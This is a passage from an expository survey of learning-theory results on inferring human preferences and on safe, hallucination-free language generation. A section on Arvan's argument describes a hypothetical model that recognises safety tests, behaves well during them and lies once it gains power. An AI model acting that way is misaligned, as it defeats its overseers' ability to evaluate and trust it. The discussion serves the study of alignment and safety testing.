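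Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which it cannot deduce from observation. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. The result rules out learning preferences from behaviour alone, but it leaves open learning them from behaviour combined with the kind of assumptions people already make about each other.

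### Assuming that people have reasons

The most common assumption is that people try to get what they want, given what they believe. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies can infer that he probably made a mistake. Psychologists have built computer models that make such inferences by assigning probabilities to combinations of beliefs and desires.

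De Font-Reaulx is mainly concerned with another problem, which is that people care about far more than their behaviour reveals. Most people would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, though few have had occasion to show it. It is still easy to predict that a stranger would object, because a scorpion threatens other things that people want, such as their health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI system could infer values from other values in the same way. On this account, the value of an outcome to a person is its intrinsic value plus the difference they expect it to make to other outcomes they value. Suppose Miriam counts having flu as −100 and not having it as 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 15 to her, even if she sees no value in vaccination itself. An observer who sees her get vaccinated can also infer that she wants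 to avoid flu.

The method makes the problem much easier if its assumption is true, because a few basic values then determine many others. But it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and de Font-Reaulx doesn't claim that it does. If Miriam wanted flu and always chose actions that defeat her own aims, she would get vaccinated too. The method rules out this possibility by assumption.

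Another approach is to infer people's preferences from their choices between short clips of an AI system's behaviour, rather than from their own behaviour. These choices may depend on false beliefs about what would happen after each clip. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that should reach some treasure quickly. In one clip, the robot takes a single step to the left edge. In the other, it takes two steps in a more promising direction. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right edge, near the treasure, may prefer the first clip. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct would conclude that the person wants the robot to be at the left edge.

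Marklund and Van Roy score each clip by the rewards it contains plus the person's estimate, right or wrong, of the rewards that will follow from the final position. If two clips end in the same position, the estimates cancel, so the choice between them depends only on the rewards they contain. They prove that if a reward function, paired with such estimates, fits all of a person's choices between clips, it also ranks complete futures as the person would.

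The proof relies on two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between complete futures. The second is that the person prefers a clip exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, in an imagined world whose long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts. The second axiom excludes anyone who picks the clip whose imagined future they like less, so the theorem separates goals from false beliefs only for people whose choices express their goals.

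### Watching someone who is still learning

People often don't know what they like until they try it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who sees a person's choices but not how rewarding they turn out to be. For example, a film service may record a new user trying several genres before settling on thrillers. What the service can learn depends on how the user makes choices.

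Suppose first that the user is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average gap between the rewards of the user's choices and those of the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. The service can then learn to recommend well by always guessing that the user's latest choice is the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, following these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the user loses by experimenting.

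But the service cannot learn how much the user likes the other genres. A user who watches thrillers every night from the start may love thrillers and hate everything else, or may like all genres equally. Both users behave identically and have no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the service's total error about the rewards grows in proportion to the number of nights, whatever method it uses. The other rewards matter if circumstances change, because a service that loses its thrillers has no basis for recommending something else.

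An observer can learn more about rewards from a user who chooses less consistently. A Boltzmann-rational user chooses each genre with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the user's current estimate of its reward and β measures how strongly rewards affect choices. If β is 1 and the user ends up watching thrillers twice as often as comedies, the rewards differ by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the user's estimates converge to the true rewards, an observer can recover the rewards from the frequencies of the choices. With high probability, the observer's average error tends to zero at a rate given by the theorem. A similar result holds when choices affect which situations come up next, but it gives less weight to situations that the user rarely enters. They offer only conjectures about another measure of error, which compares the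 patterns of choice that the true and estimated rewards would produce.

So an observer can learn more from someone who makes mistakes than from someone who always makes the best choice, if the mistakes follow a known pattern, which is again an assumption. The formula gives the same probabilities if β and R both change sign, and the theorem excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse chooser by requiring that β is not negative. The observer also has to know β and the sum of the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model does not capture the limits of human reasoning, because a person would need to estimate every reward perfectly to follow it exactly.

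### Watching the steps of a computation

All these observers see what people choose but not how they reach their choices. An observer who could also follow the reasoning might be able to learn more. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) proves results of this kind about computable functions, not about people or values.

Gold showed that a computable learner that sees only inputs and outputs cannot identify every computable function in the limit. It can't go down a list of programs to the first that fits, because some programs never produce an output, and it can't always tell whether a program will never finish or is just slow. Papazov and Flammarion show that the learner can succeed if each example includes an upper bound on the number of steps the computation took, even if the bound is correct only up to an unknown constant factor. The learner tests each program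 with a time limit equal to the bound multiplied by a constant, rejects the program if it is too slow, and tries it again later with a larger constant. Once the constant is large enough, no example will lead the learner to reject the right program.

The learner may also see the steps themselves. It sees each symbol that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes, and each move the machine makes, but not its internal state. Papazov and Flammarion compare this to a student who watches a teacher work at a blackboard but cannot see into the teacher's brain. Seeing the steps also makes every computable function learnable, provided the learner knows it is watching a Turing machine.

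Neither kind of evidence makes learning fast. The general method takes time that grows faster than exponentially with the size of the machine. Even if the learner sees every step and someone chooses the most helpful examples, no computable formula gives the amount of data a given machine requires.

These results concern Gold's obstacle, not unidentifiable preferences. Papazov and Flammarion's learner succeeds if it finds any program that gives the right outputs. Both explanations of Anna's choices meet that standard because they lead to the same behaviour. Seeing the steps of her reasoning might help an observer decide between them, but only if the observer knew which steps represent liking something and which represent disliking it. Knowing this would require another assumption about how minds work.

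### Two arguments that values cannot be learned

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that human values may be unlearnable because learning them would take too much computation. He draws on PAC learning rather than on Gold's work. Valiant wrote that only certain simple classes are known to be learnable with realistic resources, and that most others are widely conjectured not to be. Yampolskiy suggests that human values, being contradictory, may be among the classes conjectured to be unlearnable.

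This is possible but unproven. A proof that values are hard to learn in this sense would have to specify which class of functions they belong to, and Yampolskiy does not specify one. Contradictory values aren't necessarily hard to learn either, since even a short list of rules can contradict itself. And a proof that a class is hard would show only that every efficient method fails on some of its members, which might not include the values people actually have. De Font-Reaulx's scorpion example is some evidence against the claim that values are this hard to learn. People predict what strangers want in situations neither has ever faced, using a modest amount of experience. They may rely on inborn assumptions, but the task can't be intractable for every learner.

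In a 2024 article in *AI & Society*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan makes the more sweeping claim that nobody can ever reliably align a language model with human values. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025) illustrates the argument with two functions a model might have learned: to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. All the data from before that date fit both functions equally well. Infinitely many other misaligned functions also fit any finite set of tests, so Arvan concludes that safety testing can give only an illusion of safety.

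January 1, 2026 has passed, so anyone can now check whether models began to lie then. Functions like this are identifiable because the data eventually separate them. A learner can be right in the limit by guessing "always truthful" until the first lie, just as it can guess "all ravens are black" until it sees one that isn't. But Arvan is right that a learner that finds out about a lie only when it happens may find out too late. Identification in the limit doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does.

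However, the argument applies to every prediction, including predictions about people. If a bridge has stood for fifty years, its history fits infinitely many hypotheses, including that it will fall next Tuesday. This is Hume's problem of induction. Arvan proposes to control AI as societies control people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite and fits the hypothesis that it will stop working next year, so if the argument rules out safety testing, it also rules out Arvan's proposal.

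The number of misaligned functions doesn't make misalignment likely either. One can give "always truthful" a probability of 90% and divide the other 10% among infinitely many alternatives. Whether that distribution is reasonable depends on what is known about how models learn, which we can't find out by counting functions.

A stronger argument in the same article doesn't depend on infinity. Arvan points out that language models can recognise tests and deceive the people who run them, and that no test has ever given a model real power over humanity. A bridge, by contrast, doesn't behave differently during an inspection. If a model would behave well in every test but badly once it had power, no amount of testing could distinguish it from a model that would behave well in both situations. A general proof can't settle how likely this is, because that depends on evidence about particular models.

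### Values that change

Every result so far assumes that there is something fixed to learn. Gold's target language never changes, and neither does the reward function in the work of Armstrong and Mindermann or of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The film viewer in the latter work learns more about the reward function, but the function stays the same. Smart and colleagues object that current methods for training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and static. Yampolskiy adds that the values of a person and an exact copy of that person would begin to diverge as soon as the two had different experiences. Some writers go further and deny that human values exist as stable, coherent objects.

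A learner can sometimes identify preferences even when they change. If each choice reveals what a person currently prefers, and the person's preferences change only finitely many times, Putnam's method of always trusting the latest answer still works. If the changes follow a rule, the learner can try to identify the rule. But if preferences keep changing without any pattern, the learner has no final answer to converge to.

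Even in the favourable cases, convergence is the wrong standard of success, because a learner that converges on someone's final preferences may have been wrong about what they wanted for most of their life. A more useful standard would limit how far the learner falls behind each change in preferences. A learner could meet it only if preferences changed slowly or predictably enough.

Changes in behaviour are also ambiguous. A viewer who switches from comedies to thrillers may have discovered an existing taste or acquired a new one, and the choices can look the same either way. If the taste is new, the service's own recommendations may have produced it. De Font-Reaulx raises a related question about a person who smokes only because they falsely believe that smoking is nearly harmless. An assistant could serve the person's current wish or the one they would have if better informed. More data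 might reveal both wishes, but would not determine which one the assistant should learn to serve.

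## Gold's theorem applied to language models and their safety, 2024 to 2026

An assistant might behave acceptably without having identified its user's values, just as people write correct sentences without being able to state the grammar of their language. In learning theory, the corresponding task is generation in the limit, which is easier than identification. A learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs is correct and has not yet appeared in the data.

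Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable class of infinite languages, a learner given only positive data can eventually generate only new, valid strings from the target language. The languages must be infinite so that the learner never runs out of new strings. Other researchers have since used the same framework to study whether anyone can detect a language model's false outputs or prevent harmful ones.

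### Correct outputs without identification

Some classes make generation easy. Suppose the target is an arithmetic progression of integers that continues upwards forever, and the learner has seen 4 and 7. It can't tell whether the progression has a first member, or whether the step is 3 or 1. But every such progression containing 4 and 7 also contains 10, 13, 16 and so on, so the learner can safely output those. In general, a string is safe if it belongs to every language that still fits the data. For any finite class, there is a number of examples, fixed in advance, after which the learner always has infinitely many safe strings. If the only candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", it needs no examples, because every string of even length belongs to both.

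In other classes, no unseen string is certain to be correct. One example is the class of moralities that forbid at most one action, which no learner can identify from permissible behaviour. A learner can still generate by listing the actions and always choosing the second one it has not seen. If action 5 is forbidden, actions 1 to 4 will eventually appear in the data. From then on, action 5 is the first unseen action, so the learner never chooses it again. It makes finitely many mistakes but never finds out whether anything is forbidden. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) studies stricter standards, including "certifiable" generation. A learner can achieve this by waiting until infinitely many strings belong to every language that fits the data, but that never happens in this class.

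Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm works for any countable list of candidates. They call a candidate "critical" if it fits the data so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside all earlier critical ones. At step t, the learner finds the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs an unseen member of it.

This works because only finitely many candidates are listed before the true language, K. The data will eventually rule out any that lack a member of K, and the rest contain all of K. So K eventually becomes critical and remains so. The last critical candidate is then either K or a subset of K, so all its members are correct. The learner can be an ordinary program, provided it can test whether any given string belongs to any given candidate.

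This doesn't contradict Gold's theorem, because the learner may keep changing candidates forever. Gold's adversary forces a learner to keep guessing sets that are too small, but a learner that only has to generate can safely draw its outputs from those sets.

The theorem doesn't extend to all uncountable classes. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) describe an uncountable class so large that, for any learner, an adversary can choose a target and a stream on which the learner never outputs a correct string.

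### Breadth and the number of examples

The algorithm stays correct by restricting its outputs, possibly to an ever smaller part of K. This resembles mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out. An assistant that met their standard might do nothing wrong and still be of little use.

To measure breadth, researchers put all strings in a fixed order and ask what share of the first n members of K the learner ever outputs, as n grows. For Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, this share can tend to zero. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei later found an algorithm that, for every countable class, achieves a share of at least one half in the long run. No learner can guarantee more, because the adversary can show half of the strings before the learner outputs them, and strings already shown don't count toward the learner's share.

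The number of examples is a more serious obstacle. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, study how many examples guarantee correct generation. Suppose two candidate languages have exactly 1,000 strings in common. After an adversary has shown those 1,000 strings, any new string the learner generates lies outside at least one of the languages, so it may be wrong. One more example rules out one of the languages, so the guarantee takes 1,001 examples.

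Simple rules can produce a much larger overlap. For example, two languages might use an alphabet of ten symbols, numbered 1 to 10. In the first language, each odd-numbered symbol occurs at most once and each even-numbered symbol at least once. In the second, the conditions are swapped. Both languages are infinite, but they share only the strings that contain every symbol exactly once. There are 3,628,800 of these, so the learner may need 3,628,801 examples to tell the languages apart.

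For context-free grammars, a standard formalism for the syntax of programming languages, the number of examples needed has no computable bound. Arenas and colleagues show how to turn any program into two grammars whose languages share exactly 2^t strings if the program halts after t steps. A computable bound on the number of examples would therefore limit how long a halting program can run, which would solve the halting problem. For regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, a bound is computable but enormous. For three languages over two symbols, with machines of ten states each, their general guarantee requires 2^1000 examples. They also construct families of languages for which the number needed grows almost as fast.

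These are worst cases, in which the adversary begins by presenting only the ambiguous strings. Arenas and colleagues suggest that generation may be feasible in practice if the languages that models encounter have small finite overlaps, but nobody has shown that they do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem is therefore weak evidence about why language models work, since the models learn from a finite amount of text.

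### Detecting false outputs

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program could detect this. Their detector receives an endless stream of statements from K, the set of all true statements, and can check whether any given statement is among the model's possible outputs. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer to whether all the model's outputs are true.

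Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed for a countable class exactly when a learner can identify the class in the limit. Getting a detector from a learner is straightforward, because a learner that has identified K can go through all statements in order, looking for one that the model can output and that lies outside K.

For the other direction, if a detector exists, a learner can apply it to each candidate language as if that language were a model's outputs. The detector eventually rejects every candidate that contains something outside K, and the data eventually rule out every candidate that lacks something in K. Only K passes both tests, so the learner can identify it by always guessing the first candidate on the list that currently passes both.

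The list with at most one forbidden item shows how detection can fail where generation succeeds. Suppose the items are statements, at most one of them is false, and the model can output all of them. The adversary withholds the first statement until the detector reports a falsehood. The detector must eventually do so, because if the statement never appeared, it would be false. The adversary then shows that statement, withholds the next unseen one, and repeats the process. Every statement eventually appears, so the model's outputs are all true, but the detector wrongly reports a falsehood infinitely often.

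Detection becomes possible for every countable class when the data are labelled. The stream now contains every statement, marked true or false, and the detector reports a falsehood once a statement marked false matches one of the model's outputs. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training.

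The proof gives this reading only limited support. Its detector compares the model's outputs with an endless set of labelled examples, without generalising from the labels or using the list of candidate languages. Human raters judge a finite number of answers and sometimes get them wrong, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection still works when some labels are wrong. Raters also often say only which of two answers they prefer, which doesn't show whether either is true.

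Part of the argument still holds. If the detector has no other information, more true statements can't replace examples of false ones. But a single label on one of the model's false outputs is enough to show that the model produces false statements. This is a reason to have people check a model's own outputs.

Practical detectors also use information that the theorem leaves out. Karbasi and colleagues describe one that compares a model's repeated answers to the same question and treats inconsistent answers as suspect. They describe another that examines the model's internal states and was trained on sentences that people had marked true or false.

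### Avoiding harmful outputs

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second unknown language, H, containing the harmful strings, because a correct answer can still be harmful. The adversary shows all the members of K and all the members of H, each labelled with the language it comes from. From some point on, the learner must output only unseen members of K that lie outside H. If K has only finitely many members outside H, the learner must eventually output a special symbol instead, to signal that it has nothing safe to output.

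A string in both K and H may appear as a member of K long before it appears as a member of H, and the stream never marks a string as harmless. The learner faces Gold's problem again, because an unflagged string may be harmless or may not have been flagged yet.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that no learner can always identify the set of safe strings. They also argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identifying a language from positive data. In their argument, a learner uses a hypothetical safe generator to find out which candidate languages contain which others. It then sorts the candidates that fit the data, putting smaller languages before larger ones, and guesses the first.

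In the January 2026 version, this argument has a gap because it assumes that the data will at some point have ruled out every smaller rival that comes before K. The data do rule out each one eventually, but if K contains infinitely many rivals, there may be no time by which all of them have been ruled out. The learner may then return infinitely often to guesses that are too small, as in Gold's proof. Sorting can't prevent this, because Gold's theorem also covers learners that already know which languages lie inside which.

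The conclusion that safe generation is impossible in general is still correct, as an example shows directly. Suppose K really contains every positive integer and H every even one, so that the odd numbers are safe. For each n, there is a rival possibility in which K contains every even number but only the odd numbers up to n, and H contains the even numbers up to n and all the multiples of 4.

| Possibility | K | H | Safe strings |
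|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | All numbers | All even numbers | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, ... |
| Rival 5 | All even numbers, and 1, 3, 5 | 2, and all multiples of 4 | 1, 3, 5, and 6, 10, 14, ... |
| Rival 7 | All even numbers, and 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 6, and all multiples of 4 | 1, 3, 5, 7, and 10, 14, 18, ... |

The adversary first imitates rival 5, and soon shows 1, 3 and 5. If rival 5 were the truth, the only safe strings left would be even numbers such as 6 and 10, so the learner must eventually offer one of these. The adversary then switches to rival 7, which fits everything shown so far, and waits until the learner offers an even number again. By repeating this with larger and larger n, it eventually shows every number as a member of K and every even number as a member of H. The stream is therefore valid data for the truth, under which all those even numbers were harmful, so the learner never stops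 producing harmful outputs.

The task is difficult because the learner must stay inside K and avoid H while uncertain about both. Either requirement alone would be trivial to meet. The learner could stay inside K by outputting only even numbers, which belong to K under every possibility, or avoid H by outputting only odd numbers.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also claim, correctly, that a computable learner can fail even when it could identify both K and H. They reason that no program can decide whether K has any members outside H. This doesn't prove the claim, because a trial-and-error procedure could answer "nothing is safe" until it found a safe string. The stronger reason is that the learner must also recognise when only finitely many safe strings exist, and trial and error cannot settle in general whether a set is infinite.

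They identify several cases in which safe generation is possible. In one, every candidate for K has infinitely many members outside every candidate for H. The learner can then combine the smallest plausible K with the largest plausible H and always have safe strings left to generate. The example above fails this condition, because the K of rival 5 has only three members outside the set of even numbers. Safe generation is also possible if K contains only finitely many harmful strings, because all of them eventually appear in the data and the learner never repeats what it has seen. If the learner knows H in advance, as with a rule against any string that contains the word "bomb", it can remove the harmful strings from the stream and use Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm on the rest, provided that infinitely many safe strings remain.

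The obstacle would also disappear if someone accurately told the learner, after each output, whether it was acceptable. The learner could then list all the pairs of candidates for K and H that leave infinitely many safe strings, and always output an unseen string that is safe under the first pair not yet ruled out. Each mistake would rule out the pair that led to it, and only finitely many pairs come before the true one, so the learner would make finitely many mistakes. In the example, the adversary would have to say at once whether 6 was harmful, and could not change the answer later.

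This is a better argument for human feedback than the theorem about labelled data, because people need to judge only what the learner produces. But the learner still learns what is harmful by producing it, so the feedback prevents harm only if reviewers see each output before anyone else does and reliably recognise harm.

### Prompts, probabilities of harm and deadlines

Users of a language model choose the topic through prompts, but the learners studied by Karbasi and colleagues and by Anastasopoulos and colleagues receive none. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, provided that every candidate language contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. If a refusal counts as a correct continuation, a learner can meet the standard by refusing everything. If it doesn't, a request for help with a crime may have no correct continuation, in which case the theorem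 doesn't apply. The impossibility results still hold for models with prompts, because a prompt can be blank, but the positive results may not.

Generation in the limit also doesn't measure how often harm occurs or how serious it is. A learner fails if it produces one mildly harmful string in every billion outputs forever, but succeeds if it produces a million disastrous strings and then no more harmful ones. Panigrahi and colleagues relax the standard by allowing mistakes to continue at a limited rate, but this doesn't solve the example with K and H. Suppose a learner's long-run error rate is at most 10% on every rival. If the adversary imitates a rival for long enough, about 90% of the learner's outputs will be even numbers, which are harmful under the truth. The adversary can repeat this with larger and larger n, so the share of harmful outputs keeps returning to about 90%.

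An adversary this patient may never exist. If flags arrived at random with stable frequencies and the number 6 went unflagged for a long time, that would be good evidence that 6 was harmless, just as never hearing "goed" is evidence that it is incorrect. To use this evidence, a learner would need some idea of how likely people are to flag a harmful string they see.

Generation in the limit sets no deadline either. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) gives each string in the target language a time by which the learner must output it to get credit. Suppose the target is the set of all positive integers, and for each n there is a rival language containing only the numbers up to n and the powers of 2. While the adversary imitates a rival, a learner that eventually stops making mistakes must confine itself to powers of 2, and the deadlines for nearly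 all other numbers pass. By prolonging each imitation, the adversary can repeatedly push the share of strings produced on time towards zero, however generous the deadlines are.

The learner can do better if it is allowed to keep making mistakes forever, at a rate that shrinks to zero. Ganju and colleagues prove that it can then produce half of the target on time, for every countable class, as long as the deadline for the kth string grows faster than in proportion to k. They also prove that deadlines proportional to k are too strict even for this learner. A mistake here is a string outside the target, so if those strings were harmful, the learner would cause harm less and less often but might never stop.
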